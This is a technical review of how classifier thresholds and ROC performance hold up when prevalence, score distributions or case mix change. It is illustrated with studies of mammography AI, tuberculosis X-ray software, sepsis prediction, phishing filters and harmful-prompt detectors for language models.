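*Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on detecting early cancerous changes in the oesophagus, names sample selection and the seasons as common causes of prevalence shift. It identifies three steps that need special care when prevalence shifts: recalibrating the model, choosing the decision rule and assessing performance.

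If the scores are calibrated probabilities, recalibrating them for pure label shift takes one formula. The likelihood ratio at each score has not changed, so only the prevalence odds need replacing. With π as the old prevalence and π′ as the new one, a probability p becomes p′, where

p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

Solving for p′ gives

p′ = (p × π′/π) / (p × π′/π + (1 − p) × (1 − π′)/(1 − π))

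Elkan proves an equivalent formula. Flores and colleagues show that the correction adds the same amount to every case's log odds. It therefore keeps the cases in the same order.

When prevalence falls from 50% to 5% in the two-normal example, the probability at a score of 1 drops from 50% to 5%, and the probability at a score of 2.47 drops from 95% to 50%. If both types of error have equal costs, a user can either correct the probabilities and keep the threshold at 50%, or leave the probabilities unchanged and raise the threshold to 95%. Doing both would correct for the change twice.

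Some models need this correction from first use because, as Flores and colleagues note, developers of medical models often train them on samples with a more even mix of classes than occurs in the clinic. Developers also rebalance training data to account for error costs. Elkan argues that rebalancing has little effect on several standard learning methods, and recommends training on the original data and then using the costs to set the threshold.

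The correction leaves the size of any error in the log odds unchanged, but the resulting error in probability can grow. Suppose the old model gives a case a probability of 97% when the correct probability is 95%. After the correction for a fall in prevalence from 50% to 5%, the model gives 63% when the correct probability is 50%. With a decision threshold of 50%, the error was too small to matter before the correction, but it can now change the decision.

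Changes in prevalence and in the cost of errors are one reason to care about a model's performance at more than one threshold. Flores and colleagues point out that if costs and prevalence are fixed, the model needs to be calibrated only at the threshold, as long as the cases it places above or below the threshold have true probabilities on the same side. If prevalence could be anywhere from 5% to 50%, with equal costs, the original probabilities must be accurate from 50% to 95%. A model tuned only to sort cases at 50% may be of little use for identifying those above 95%.

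Elkan gives naive Bayes as an example of a model that ranks cases well but is poorly calibrated. It treats features as independent within each class and tends to produce probabilities too close to 0 or 1. He suggests choosing the threshold for such a model by testing candidates on data. After label shift, a developer can still use the old labelled cases by weighting each positive by π′/π and each negative by (1 − π′)/(1 − π). If prevalence falls from 50% to 5%, the weights are 0.1 and 1.9. The threshold with the lowest weighted cost is an estimate of the best one for the new population.

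This estimate may be rough. In the two-normal example, only about seven in every 1,000 negatives score above 2.47, so a validation set that was large enough for the old threshold may be too small for the new one. Both this method and the formula also require the new prevalence, which the user may have to estimate.

### Thresholds that failed to carry over in chest X-rays

Real changes often combine label shift with other shifts. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) trained nine image classifiers to detect pneumonia in children's chest X-rays. They chose each threshold by maximising the Youden index on 770 validation images, then tested the models on the dataset's official test set of 618 images.

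Switching from the default threshold of 0.5 to the tuned one changed balanced accuracy (one minus the balanced error) by 0.090 on average. Vangala and colleagues compare this with a difference of 0.026 in AUC across eight pretrained architectures. That comparison mixes two measures, and the AUCs in their results table range more widely, from 0.893 to 0.974. Balanced accuracy for the same architectures ranges from 0.768 to 0.828, a spread of 0.060. The choice of threshold still mattered more than the choice of architecture, but the gap is smaller than in their comparison.

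The tuned thresholds performed better than a threshold of 0.5 but well below the best possible thresholds. Their average balanced accuracy on the test set was 0.787, compared with 0.870 for thresholds chosen using the test labels, which a real user would not have.

A change in prevalence alone cannot explain this gap, because under pure label shift, thresholds tuned with the Youden index would have remained close to the best for balanced accuracy. The images had also changed, especially those of healthy children. A classifier trained to distinguish training-pool images from test images had an AUC of 0.898 on normal X-rays and 0.664 on those with pneumonia. At their tuned thresholds, the pretrained models detected at least 96% of pneumonia cases but correctly classified only 56% to 67% of healthy children as normal.

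Even so, Vangala and colleagues assumed a prevalence for the test set and, without using any test labels, set the threshold so that the share of test images flagged matched it. Balanced accuracy rose to 0.863, closing 92% of the gap. If the assumed prevalence is right, this rule makes the number of false alarms equal the number of misses. It therefore raises the threshold when healthy children's scores drift upwards, a problem that the prevalence correction for probabilities would not fix.

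Setting the threshold so that the share flagged equals the prevalence does not always minimise errors. In the two-normal example at 5% prevalence, it gives an error rate of 4.8%, compared with 4.05% at the best threshold and 5% for flagging nobody. Vangala and colleagues do not recommend this method as a general rule, because users may not have a reliable figure for prevalence.

Calibration did not carry over well either. The team used temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by a constant fitted on the validation data. This reduced the average calibration error on the test set only from 0.172 to 0.169 and made calibration worse in 9 of 26 runs. Anyone applying the prevalence correction to these models would have started from inaccurate probabilities.

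### An apparent improvement that came from the threshold

A fixed threshold can also make one model look better than another when prevalence changes. Langseth, Hellton and Hammer (2026), in *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction*, asked language models to suggest how strongly each feature should affect a prediction. They fitted logistic regressions that pulled the coefficients towards these suggestions, and a baseline that pulled them towards zero. On one dataset, they trained the models to predict diabetes in women aged 29 or under, 21.2% of whom had it, and tested them on older women, 49.5% of whom had it.

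With the threshold at 0.5, the suggestions appeared to raise F1 by 0.089 (95% confidence interval 0.039 to 0.143), but that threshold was too high for the older women. If the change had been pure label shift, a model probability of 50% would have corresponded to a true probability of about 78%, so both models failed to flag many women who were more likely than not to have diabetes. The model with the suggestions flagged more of these women because its probabilities were more extreme.

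Langseth and colleagues then let every model, including the baseline, choose its threshold by cross-validation on the younger women. All of them chose 0.25, and the significant gain disappeared. The baseline's F1 rose by 0.166 to 0.724, above the 0.647 that the model with the suggestions had reached at a threshold of 0.5. A smaller gain of 0.048 on heart disease data also lost its significance. On that dataset, the suggestions still improved log loss, which measures the quality of the probabilities without using a threshold, by about 12% on average.

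Tuning the baseline's threshold as well made the comparison fair, but it did not adapt either model to the older women. The threshold of 0.25 worked well on them partly by luck. Maximising F1 on the younger women had already produced a threshold below 0.5, and a low threshold also suited the higher prevalence among the older women. If prevalence had fallen instead, the best threshold for the same scores would have moved up, away from the one tuned on the younger women.

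## Changes that move the scores

The prevalence correction assumes that the scores within each class stay the same. New equipment, new software or a new source of cases can raise or lower those scores. Kelly and colleagues found such a difference between two mammography machines from one manufacturer. In their retrospective data from five UK screening services, the AI system recalled 6.3% of women imaged on the Hologic Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of those imaged on the newer Selenia Dimensions. The newer machine produced only 4,692 of the mammograms, compared with 77,840 from the older one, so its higher recall rate barely affected the overall figures.

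### Why AUC does not show the change

A strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves the ROC curve and the AUC unchanged, because each old threshold corresponds to a new one that flags the same cases. *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) proves the same result for the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal.

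In the two-normal example, suppose a new scanner lowers every score by 1, so that the negatives have a mean of −1 and the positives a mean of 1. The AUC is still 0.92, but if the threshold stays at 1, sensitivity falls from 84.1% to 50% and the false positive rate falls from 15.9% to 2.3%. Lowering the threshold to 0 would restore both rates without retraining.

The share of cases flagged does change, but you can't identify the cause from that share alone. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the score shift lowers it from 50% to 26%. A fall in prevalence from 50% to 15%, with no change in the scores within each class, would have the same effect. If false positives and false negatives are equally harmful, the threshold should go down to 0 after the score shift but up to 1.87 after the fall in prevalence. A clinic that reacted only to the flagged share could therefore move its threshold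 the wrong way.

A score shift that affects only some of the cases can change the AUC. If the new scanner handles half of them, the AUC for all cases together falls from 0.92 to 0.90, because positives from the new scanner score lower relative to negatives from the old one. The AUC within each scanner is still 0.92. No single threshold suits both scanners, and the best common one, 0.5, gives a balanced error of 18.8%, compared with 15.9% if each scanner has its own threshold.

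A change in the data often damages the ranking as well as moving the scores. Zhou and Wang tested a published detector of synthetic speech that accepts a recording as genuine if it scores above a threshold. On recordings from the collection used to develop it, the equal error rate was 0.21%. They kept the threshold that gave this rate and applied it to 31,779 recordings from another collection, called In-the-Wild. The detector rejected 78.7% of the genuine recordings and accepted 0.3% of the fakes, an average error of 39.5%. The ranking also got worse, with an equal error rate of 11.2% on the new recordings. Resetting the threshold on those recordings would have reduced the average error to 11.2% or less, so most of the increase in error came from keeping the old threshold.

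On part of a third collection, the equal error rate was 7.9%, and the old threshold rejected 33.9% of genuine speech. Datasets with similar equal error rates can therefore have very different error rates at a fixed threshold.

### New versions of the same software

Tuberculosis programmes use software that scores chest X-rays, and they send people with high scores for a sputum test. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, ran three successive versions of one such program on X-rays of 9,912 people in rural South Africa. They measured accuracy on the 4,976 people with sputum results, 99 of whom had tuberculosis. The AUCs were 0.78, 0.79 and 0.80, with no significant difference between them, but the scores had very different distributions:

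| Version | Median score | Sensitivity at 40 | Specificity at 40 | Threshold closest to the radiologist's sensitivity | Specificity at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28 | 79.8% | 57.4% | 40 | 57.4% |
| 6 | 35 | 88.9% | 33.3% | 47 | 62.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 66.7% | 84.6% | 20 | 56.6% |

A programme that updated from version 6 to version 7 and kept its threshold at 40 would miss 33 of the 99 people with tuberculosis instead of 11. It would also send 10.3% of participants for a sputum test instead of 45.9%, which managers might mistake for an improvement.

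The researchers asked for sputum mainly from people who had symptoms or scored above 25 on version 5, so the specificities apply to that group, not to everyone screened. Versions with similar AUCs may also rank individual people differently. Still, giving each version its own threshold narrows the spread in specificity from 51 percentage points at the common threshold to no more than 6.

A software update can improve the AUC and still make results worse at the old threshold. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, compared two versions of this software on 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had tuberculosis. The AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.78, which was statistically significant. The median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61. At the old threshold of 0.217, the update raised sensitivity from 90.4% to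 96.4% but cut specificity from 45.8% to 23.1%. A programme would have run 36.4% more sputum tests to find 6.7% more cases.

A new threshold of 0.480 brought sensitivity back to 90.4% and specificity to 43.2%. Despite the better AUC, specificity at the sensitivity the programme wanted was not significantly different from the old version's. Most of the improvement was at sensitivities between 25% and 75%, which are lower than screening programmes normally accept.

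*Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* reports a similar pattern in South Africa and Lesotho, where version 7 had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.83 for version 6, but needed very different thresholds. Fehr and colleagues complain that developers treat the changes between versions as proprietary, so users cannot tell whether an update affects the scores or only the speed. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) reports that retraining causes the same problem in security software. Berlin's method automatically realigns each new model's scores so that they correspond to fixed false positive rates.

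The scores can also move when the AI stays the same but the equipment that produces its images changes. Ciurescu and colleagues describe a UK regional screening programme in which the vendor's preset threshold gave a recall rate of 48.3%, and local calibration cut it to 13.0%. A software upgrade on the mammography machines roughly tripled the recall rate, so the programme needed a separate threshold for each software version.

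Mammography systems are upgraded at different times in different places. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered most of the machines in the UK screening programme (498) and found a range of image processing versions, processing settings and radiation doses. The audit did not measure how these differences affect AI scores.

### One AI program on three mammography machines

A single threshold can perform differently on different machines because the scores vary between them, as a Swiss study by Blum and colleagues found. They ran a commercial program, which scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, on 22,673 mammograms taken in 2022 and 2023 at six sites. Of the women's 130 cancers, radiologists found 115 at screening and 15 came to light within the following year. The median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE machines and 3 on Philips machines. After adjustment for age,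 breast density and medical history, the average score on the Philips machines was still about 10 points lower than on the others.

Blum and colleagues chose thresholds by maximising the Youden index, once for all the mammograms together and once for each type of machine:

| | Siemens | GE | Philips | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 | 22,673 |
| Cancers | 74 | 21 | 35 | 130 |
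| **Common threshold** | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| Flagged | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% | 18.6% |
| Sensitivity | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% | 83.8% |
| Specificity | 76.9% | 77.6% | 95.4% | 81.8% |
| **Separate thresholds** | 37 | 30 | 16 | – |
| Flagged | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% | 12.7% |
| Sensitivity | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% | 85.4% |
| Specificity | 87.6% | 83.1% | 92.0% | 87.7% |

At the common threshold, the program missed 12 of the 35 cancers on the Philips machines. With separate thresholds, it caught four more cancers there and two fewer on the Siemens machines. The change had a larger effect on false alarms. The program flagged about 1,300 fewer women in all, mainly because the Siemens threshold rose from 23 to 37.

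The median score on Philips machines was 7 points lower than on Siemens machines across all mammograms, but 47 points lower (28 versus 75) among cancers found at screening. Subtracting a fixed amount from the Siemens scores would not reproduce both Philips medians, but multiplying them by about a third would come close. Rescaling of this kind would leave the ROC curve unchanged, and a separate threshold for Philips machines would fully correct for it.

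The ranking also seems to have been weaker. Even with its own threshold, the program would have detected 4.68 cancers per 1,000 women on the Philips machines, whereas radiologists had detected 5.73. Blum and colleagues suspect that the developer trained the program on too few Philips images. A company executive told them that most training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The researchers conclude that clinics may need to stop using the program on some machines. However, the comparison favours the radiologists, because a cancer counted as found at screening only if they had found it. There were also only 35 cancers, so the 95% confidence interval for the program's sensitivity on the Philips machines is wide (59.9% to 89.6%) and includes its estimated sensitivity on the Siemens machines.

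The gain from separate thresholds is also uncertain because Blum and colleagues measured accuracy on the same mammograms that they used to choose the thresholds. They had too few cancers to set some aside for testing. On those mammograms, a machine's own threshold could not have a lower Youden index than the common one, even if the machines had differed only by chance. The GE threshold is based on only 21 cancers. The evidence that the scores differ between machines is much stronger, because it comes from thousands of women on each type of machine and does not depend on exactly where the best thresholds lie.

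### A threshold tuned on the cases that defined the score

The way a developer computes scores can also make them differ between two samples. In *SECURE-AI*, Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) added a false-alarm filter to an existing cough detector. The filter measures the Mahalanobis distance between each sound the detector labels a cough and a reference group of correctly detected coughs, and rejects the sound if the distance is above a threshold. This distance accounts for the spread of the detector's internal features and the correlations between them.

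The researchers divided a public collection of recordings into a validation half and a test half with similar shares of coughs. A distance threshold of 39.5 gave the highest F1 on the validation half, 82.0%, but an F1 of only 34.3% on the test half. The true positive rate fell from 71.1% to 21.3%, while precision fell only from 96.8% to 88.6%.

Solkhan and colleagues trace the failure to the reference group, which consisted of the correctly detected coughs in the validation half. Because these coughs defined the reference, they were close to it, with an average distance of 30.8, compared with 44.7 for correctly detected coughs in the test half. A threshold of 39.5 lies between the two averages, so it kept most of the real coughs in the validation half and rejected most of those in the test half.

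This overlap alone could account for the gap. With d features, the squared distances of the reference cases from their own centre average about d, so a distance of 30.8 implies about 950 features. If the features have a normal distribution and the reference group contains n cases, the squared distance of new coughs from the same population averages about

dn / (n − d − 2)

The test half had 1,899 correctly detected coughs. If the validation half had a similar number, the formula gives a distance of about 44, close to the observed 44.7, so a distance this large could arise even if the two halves did not differ.

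Solkhan and colleagues conclude that such thresholds do not transfer between distributions and that users should calibrate them on recordings from their own surroundings. A simpler precaution, suggested by their explanation, is to define the reference group with one set of coughs and tune the threshold on another.

The overlap also made real coughs and false alarms look easier to separate on the validation half than they were, because it shortened the distances of the real coughs but not those of the false alarms. An AUC measured there would have been too high, but the researchers measured theirs on the test half, where it was 0.86. With a threshold chosen using the test labels, the filter could keep 90% of the correctly detected coughs and remove 65% of the false alarms.

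### Measuring how far the scores have moved

Roberts and colleagues propose several measures to report alongside the AUC. The most direct one compares sensitivity and specificity between validation and test data at every threshold. For scores between 0 and 1, with V for validation and T for test, it is

drift = ∫₀¹ [(TPR_V(t) − TPR_T(t))² + (FPR_V(t) − FPR_T(t))²] dt

A change in specificity is the same size as the change in the false positive rate, so the formula can use either. The drift is 0 if both rates stay the same at every threshold. In the two-normal example, with scores converted to probabilities at 50% prevalence, lowering every underlying score by 1 gives a drift of about 0.125 but does not change the AUC.

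The result depends on the scale of the scores. Dividing all the probabilities by 100 before and after the shift reduces the drift to 0.00125, because no case then scores above 0.01 and the two samples give identical results at every higher threshold. The shift still does just as much damage at the thresholds that matter. A developer can use the measure to follow one model over time, but it may be misleading when comparing models whose scores have different distributions.

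If the threshold is already known, comparing the two rates at that threshold is simpler. Zhou and Wang recommend that developers report the equal error rate and the error rates at a threshold carried over from the original data.

Roberts and colleagues also suggest two measures that need only one labelled dataset, so a developer can use them before applying the model to new data. To measure robustness to bias, the developer subtracts larger and larger amounts from the positives' scores and recalculates the AUC each time. In the two-normal example, the AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.76 when the amount is 1 and to 0.5 when it is 2. To measure robustness to noise, the developer adds random errors to all the scores. Normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 would reduce the AUC to 0.84. In both cases the measure is the area under the resulting curve of AUC values, divided by the original AUC.

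These two measures describe how much disturbance the ranking can withstand. They do not show how performance at a fixed threshold changes when the scores of both classes shift by the same amount, because the ranking does not change however large the shift is. Their values also depend on the scale of the scores, since subtracting 1 matters less if scores range from 0 to 100 than if they range from 0 to 1.

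The last proposal is a table of Wasserstein distances between the score distributions of the two classes in the two datasets. The Wasserstein distance measures how far scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Each class should stay close to its earlier position and far from the other class. When every score in the two-normal example falls by 1, the new positives have a mean of 1, which makes them as close to the old negatives (mean 0) as to the old positives (mean 2). This is why the old threshold misses half of them.

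Roberts and colleagues illustrate these measures with example data and offer them as a starting point. They do not test whether a poor value predicts failure in use.

### How much a plateau protects

If every score falls by δ, a threshold of t has the same effect as t + δ had before. Sensitivity falls by the share of positives that used to score between t and t + δ, and the false positive rate falls by the share of negatives in that range. A plateau helps if few cases lie in that range, which depends on how wide the plateau is compared with the shift.

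Some scores cluster near a useful threshold. In the South African tuberculosis data, raising the threshold for version 6 from 40 to 47 increased specificity from 33.3% to 62.6%, so about 29% of the people without tuberculosis must have scored between these two values. A seven-point shift on the 100-point scale could move all of them across the threshold.

The width of a gap and the size of a shift can be compared only if they are measured on the same scale. The version of the two-normal example with a gap adds 3 to every score of 1 or more, so no case scores between 1 and 4. A threshold of 2.5 is inside this gap. If all the final scores fall by 1, the gap moves to between 0 and 3, and the threshold still gives a sensitivity of 84.1% and a false positive rate of 15.9%. If they fall by 2 instead, the threshold is above the gap, and sensitivity drops to 69.1%.

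A new scanner changes the image before the model computes a score. Suppose it lowers the underlying scores by 1, and the model then adds 3 to those that are still at least 1. The gap between 1 and 4 remains, and the threshold of 2.5 is well inside it. But sensitivity still falls to 50%, as it would without a gap, because some positive cases drop below 1 before the model adds 3 and so don't get the increase.

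Overconfident probabilities can create the same false impression of safety. Suppose a neural network multiplies the log odds in the two-normal example by five, which pushes most probabilities towards 0 or 1. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% then increases the balanced error only from 15.9% to 16.4%. With calibrated probabilities, it would increase to 27.9%. The overconfident network appears to tolerate a badly placed threshold, but a change in the data can hurt it just as much. If a new scanner lowers the underlying scores by 1, the overconfident and calibrated versions both catch only 50% of positives at a threshold of 50%.

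Better separation of the classes protects against a shift in scores, as it does against a poorly tuned threshold. If the positives have a mean of 2 and the threshold is at the midpoint between the class means, lowering every score by 1 raises the balanced error from 15.9% to 26.1%. If the positives have a mean of 4 and the threshold is again at the midpoint, the same shift raises the error from 2.3% to 8.0%.

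Even a classifier that separates the classes very well fails if the scores shift far enough. On its original data, Zhou and Wang's speech detector had equal error rates of about 0.2% for both kinds of error at any threshold from 4.97 to 5.44. On the In-the-Wild recordings, it rejected 78.7% of genuine speech at the lower end of that range and 80.2% at the upper end. The stable error rates on the original data did not indicate how far the scores of genuine speech would fall.

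Data from several machines or sites help a developer judge a plateau, because the differences between them give some idea of the shifts to expect. In the Swiss data, the median score for cancers was 47 points lower on Philips machines than on Siemens machines. A plateau ten points wide would have been far too narrow for a shift of that size.

### Thresholds set for very few false alarms

A small upward shift can multiply the number of false alarms when the threshold is high. The table shows the effect in the two-normal example if the scores of negatives rise by 0.5:

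| Threshold | False positive rate before | False positive rate after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 1.9 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 3.4% | 3.4 |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 0.48% | 4.8 |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 0.064% | 6.4 |

If the positives' scores rise by the same amount, the AUC does not change, and the false positive rates are the same as in the table.

The ratio grows because the density of a normal distribution falls by a larger proportion with each step into its upper tail. When the mean rises by δ, the density of negatives at a score of t is multiplied by e^(tδ − δ²/2), which increases with t. By contrast, if the share of negatives above a threshold shrank exponentially as the threshold rose, a given shift would multiply the false positive rate by the same factor at every threshold.

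In percentage points, the false alarm rate changes least at the highest thresholds. Among a million harmless cases, the shift adds about 150,000 false alarms at a threshold of 1 and about 3,800 at 3.09. But an organisation that limits false alarms to 0.1% of harmless cases may have enough staff to review only 1,000, and it would now have about 4,800. A larger sample of old negatives would reduce sampling error in the threshold but would not correct for the shift.

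Phishing filters can flag far more legitimate mail than their thresholds were set to allow. Privacy rules make it hard for organisations to collect and label their own legitimate mail, so they often set thresholds on public collections. In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) set thresholds on older public mail so that trained classifiers would flag 1% of legitimate messages. On a newer collection, DataPhish 2025, the classifiers flagged between 20.2% and 22.9% of legitimate messages. At those rates, a hospital that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day would get about 2,000 false alarms instead of 100. If scores for legitimate mail are normally distributed, a shift of about 1.5 standard deviations towards the threshold raises the share flagged from 1% to 20%.

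Hakim and colleagues also tried a threshold higher than the score of every legitimate email in the older validation set, but it still flagged 8.9% of the newer legitimate mail. The classifiers could separate phishing from legitimate mail well if the researchers chose the thresholds on the newer collection.

Hakim and colleagues then built a detector whose scores depend only on fixed rules and on similarity to known phishing emails. They expected these scores to move less because phishing campaigns reach many organisations, while legitimate mail differs between organisations. With a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate on the older mail, the detector flagged 5.4% of the newer legitimate mail and caught 86.4% of the phishing. Its false positive rate was about a quarter of the trained classifiers' rate but still more than five times the 1% limit.

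Detectors of harmful prompts to language models have a similar problem. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on four language models. Four detectors use signals from inside the language model, and the fifth measures how unusual the text is. The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then applied it to harmless prompts that real users had sent to chatbots, 500 each from the ToxicChat and WildChat collections.

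One detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts, depending on the language model. On WildChat, the rate was above 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and language model, including one at 5.2%, and was 1.6% in the other.

Thresholds based on 200 prompts are imprecise. The researchers calculated that chance alone could produce rates of up to about 9%, but most of the combinations exceeded that. When they set MTK's threshold on an equally small number of real prompts, MTK flagged fewer harmless prompts than it did with the threshold from Dolly, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit signs of an attack made little difference, although WildChat's harmless labels were assigned automatically and may contain other errors.

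Dolly also supplied some of the harmless examples that two of the detectors, including MTK, use to compute their scores. The researchers kept these examples out of the prompts used to set the threshold, but other Dolly prompts still scored lower than real ones, which made the threshold too low. This is a milder form of the overlap in the cough study. The overlap cannot be the whole explanation, because GradSafe, which does not use Dolly in its scores, flagged between 7.8% and 30.4% of harmless ToxicChat prompts. Thresholds set on either collection of real prompts carried over to the other better than thresholds set on Dolly did, though not exactly.

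## Changes that alter the ROC curve itself

Resetting the threshold works after a score shift because the model still ranks cases as well as before. It is not enough when positives become harder to tell from negatives. Suppose the positives in the two-normal example fall to a mean of 1 while the negatives keep a mean of 0, perhaps because a clinic starts seeing patients at an earlier stage of disease. The AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.76, and the true positive rate drops at every threshold. Even with the threshold reset to the new midpoint, the balanced error rises from 15.9% to 30.9%. The Swiss screening results on Philips machines may be a real example, since they stayed weak even with a separate threshold.

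An ROC curve shows how well a model separates one particular set of positives and negatives across all thresholds. Even if the curve is high, the next population may contain cases that are harder to separate, and checking more thresholds on the same data cannot reveal this.

### The 2005 debate about prevalence

The ROC curve stays the same under label shift, and advocates of ROC analysis have long counted this among its main advantages. In *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, Webb and Ting (2005) doubted that prevalence often changes this way. They argued that an ROC curve from one population is an unreliable guide to another when a class contains subclasses whose frequencies vary at different rates, or when a case's attributes cause its class.

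They illustrated the problem with a golfer who plays only when the weather is pleasant and there are no other commitments. Suppose a classifier looks only at the weather and predicts a game on every pleasant day. It never misses a game, so its true positive rate is always 100%. Its false positive rate is the share of days without golf that are pleasant, and this depends on why the golfer plays more or less often. If weather and commitments are independent, the rates are:

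| Pleasant days | Free days | Days with golf | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% | 17% |
| 80% | 50% | 40% | 67% |

Prevalence rises from 25% to 40% in both lower rows. The false positive rate halves if the golfer has more free time and doubles if the weather improves.

Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, accepted this argument for domains where the features cause the class, as the weather does in the golf example, but replied that in many other domains the class causes the features. An epidemic, for example, raises prevalence but leaves the symptoms of the infected unchanged unless the organism mutates. They also described a factory that coats fluorescent tubes with heated vapour. As the heating elements age, they fail more often and produce more defective tubes, but the defects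 look the same as before. In both examples, prevalence changes while the true and false positive rates stay the same.

They also conceded a problem in mobile phone fraud, their own kind of domain. Legitimate customers include business users, teenagers and people who keep a phone for emergencies, and fraudsters may fall into groups as well. If one group grows faster than the others, the behaviour of the whole class changes, and the error rates may change too.

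Webb and Ting show that knowing prevalence has changed is not enough to infer that the ROC curve is stable. A developer also needs a reason to believe that the mix of cases within each class has not changed. Fawcett and Flach show that such reasons sometimes exist, but not that they are common. They say it is impossible to state which kind of domain should be more prevalent in machine learning.

Their concession applies more widely than the fraud example suggests, because most diseases have mild and severe forms. Even in an epidemic, publicity may bring in people with milder symptoms, or the infection may spread from children to the elderly. The ROC curve can therefore change even when the disease causes the symptoms.

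Fawcett and Flach make a good practical point that critics of an assumption should offer an alternative. Accuracy and precision, which depend on prevalence, are no safer than the ROC curve.

### A change in the mix of mild and severe cases

Suppose a test's threshold catches 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones. If half of the positives are mild, the sensitivity is

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%

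If the mild share rises to 80%, it becomes

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%

The test performs as well on each kind of case as before. Prevalence may not have changed either, so a clinic that tracked only the number of sick patients would have no warning.

Lowering the threshold can restore the sensitivity, but it also raises the false positive rate. Suppose the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the original threshold gives a false positive rate of 10%. If the negatives have a mean of 0, the threshold is 1.28, and the means are 1.53 for mild cases and 2.93 for severe cases. When the mild share rises from 50% to 80%, the AUC falls from 0.92 to 0.89. To catch 77.5% of positives again, the clinic must lower its threshold to about 0.94, which raises the false positive rate to about 17%.

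The mix of negatives affects the ROC curve in the same way. A model may separate patients with pneumonia easily from healthy people but poorly from patients with heart failure. Its AUC will be lower in a hospital where more of the negatives have heart failure, even if the pneumonia cases are identical.

### What survives each kind of shift

A developer who applies a model to a new population may hope to keep the ROC curve, the threshold, or both. The threshold here is a cutoff on the model's probabilities, set from error costs.

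| Change | ROC curve | Threshold set from error costs |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Stays the same | Must change, unless the user corrects the probabilities for the new prevalence |
| Covariate shift | Can change | Stays right if the probabilities are correct for each input |
| Concept drift | Can change | Can become wrong |

Covariate shift can lower the curve even when the model makes no mistakes about risk. Suppose a model sorts patients into four groups and gives each group its true risk of disease. Two hospitals see the groups in different proportions:

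| True risk | Share of patients, hospital A | Share of patients, hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 10% |
| 40% | 10% | 40% |
| 60% | 10% | 40% |
| 90% | 40% | 10% |

Half of the patients have the disease at each hospital. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the right threshold is 50% at both, because the best decision for a patient depends only on that patient's risk and how bad each error is. At this threshold, hospital A has a true positive rate of 84% and a false positive rate of 16%, with an AUC of 0.89. Hospital B has rates of 66% and 34%, with an AUC of 0.71. Hospital B's error rate is more than twice as high, but no other threshold would lower it. To lower it, the hospital would need information that separates the patients in the middle groups.

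The table's condition that the probabilities are correct for each input is stricter than calibration. Suppose a model cannot distinguish two equally common kinds of patient with risks of 30% and 70%, and gives all of them 50%. It is well calibrated, because half of these patients turn out positive. If the lower-risk kind grows to 80% of the group, only 38% turn out positive. A user with a threshold of 45% would still flag all of them, although flagging none would now be better on average.

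*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) connects the first two rows of the table to Fawcett and Flach's causal distinction. When a model predicts an effect from its causes, as in many prognoses, a change in the mix of patients shifts the inputs. Calibration then carries over, but discrimination, the ability to separate the classes, does not. The reverse holds when a model infers a cause from its effects, as in many diagnoses, because the change shifts the prevalence instead. This partly answers Fawcett and Flach's demand for an alternative to the ROC curve, since users can rely on well-founded probabilities where features cause the class. For diagnosis, the paper still assumes that the cases within each class look the same as before.

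Concept drift may leave nothing that a user can carry over to the new data. If a new treatment cut the risk in the 60% group to 30%, a user who kept the old probabilities and the 50% threshold would flag these patients even though most of them were well. The example of mild and severe disease also belongs in this row. With 50% prevalence, a patient who scores at the original threshold of 1.28 has a 58% chance of being positive before the mix changes and a 65% chance afterwards. The relation between scores and disease has changed, although the distribution of scores within each form of the disease has not.

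### One sepsis model in four health systems

Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is a case where both the patients and the model's accuracy vary widely between hospitals. Epic Systems, a maker of electronic health records, sells a model that scores each hospital patient's risk from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. By August 2025, Epic reported that organisations with 731 hospitals were using the model's second version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 hospital encounters (emergency visits and admissions) in four US health systems. For each system, they found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of the encounters with sepsis:

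| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
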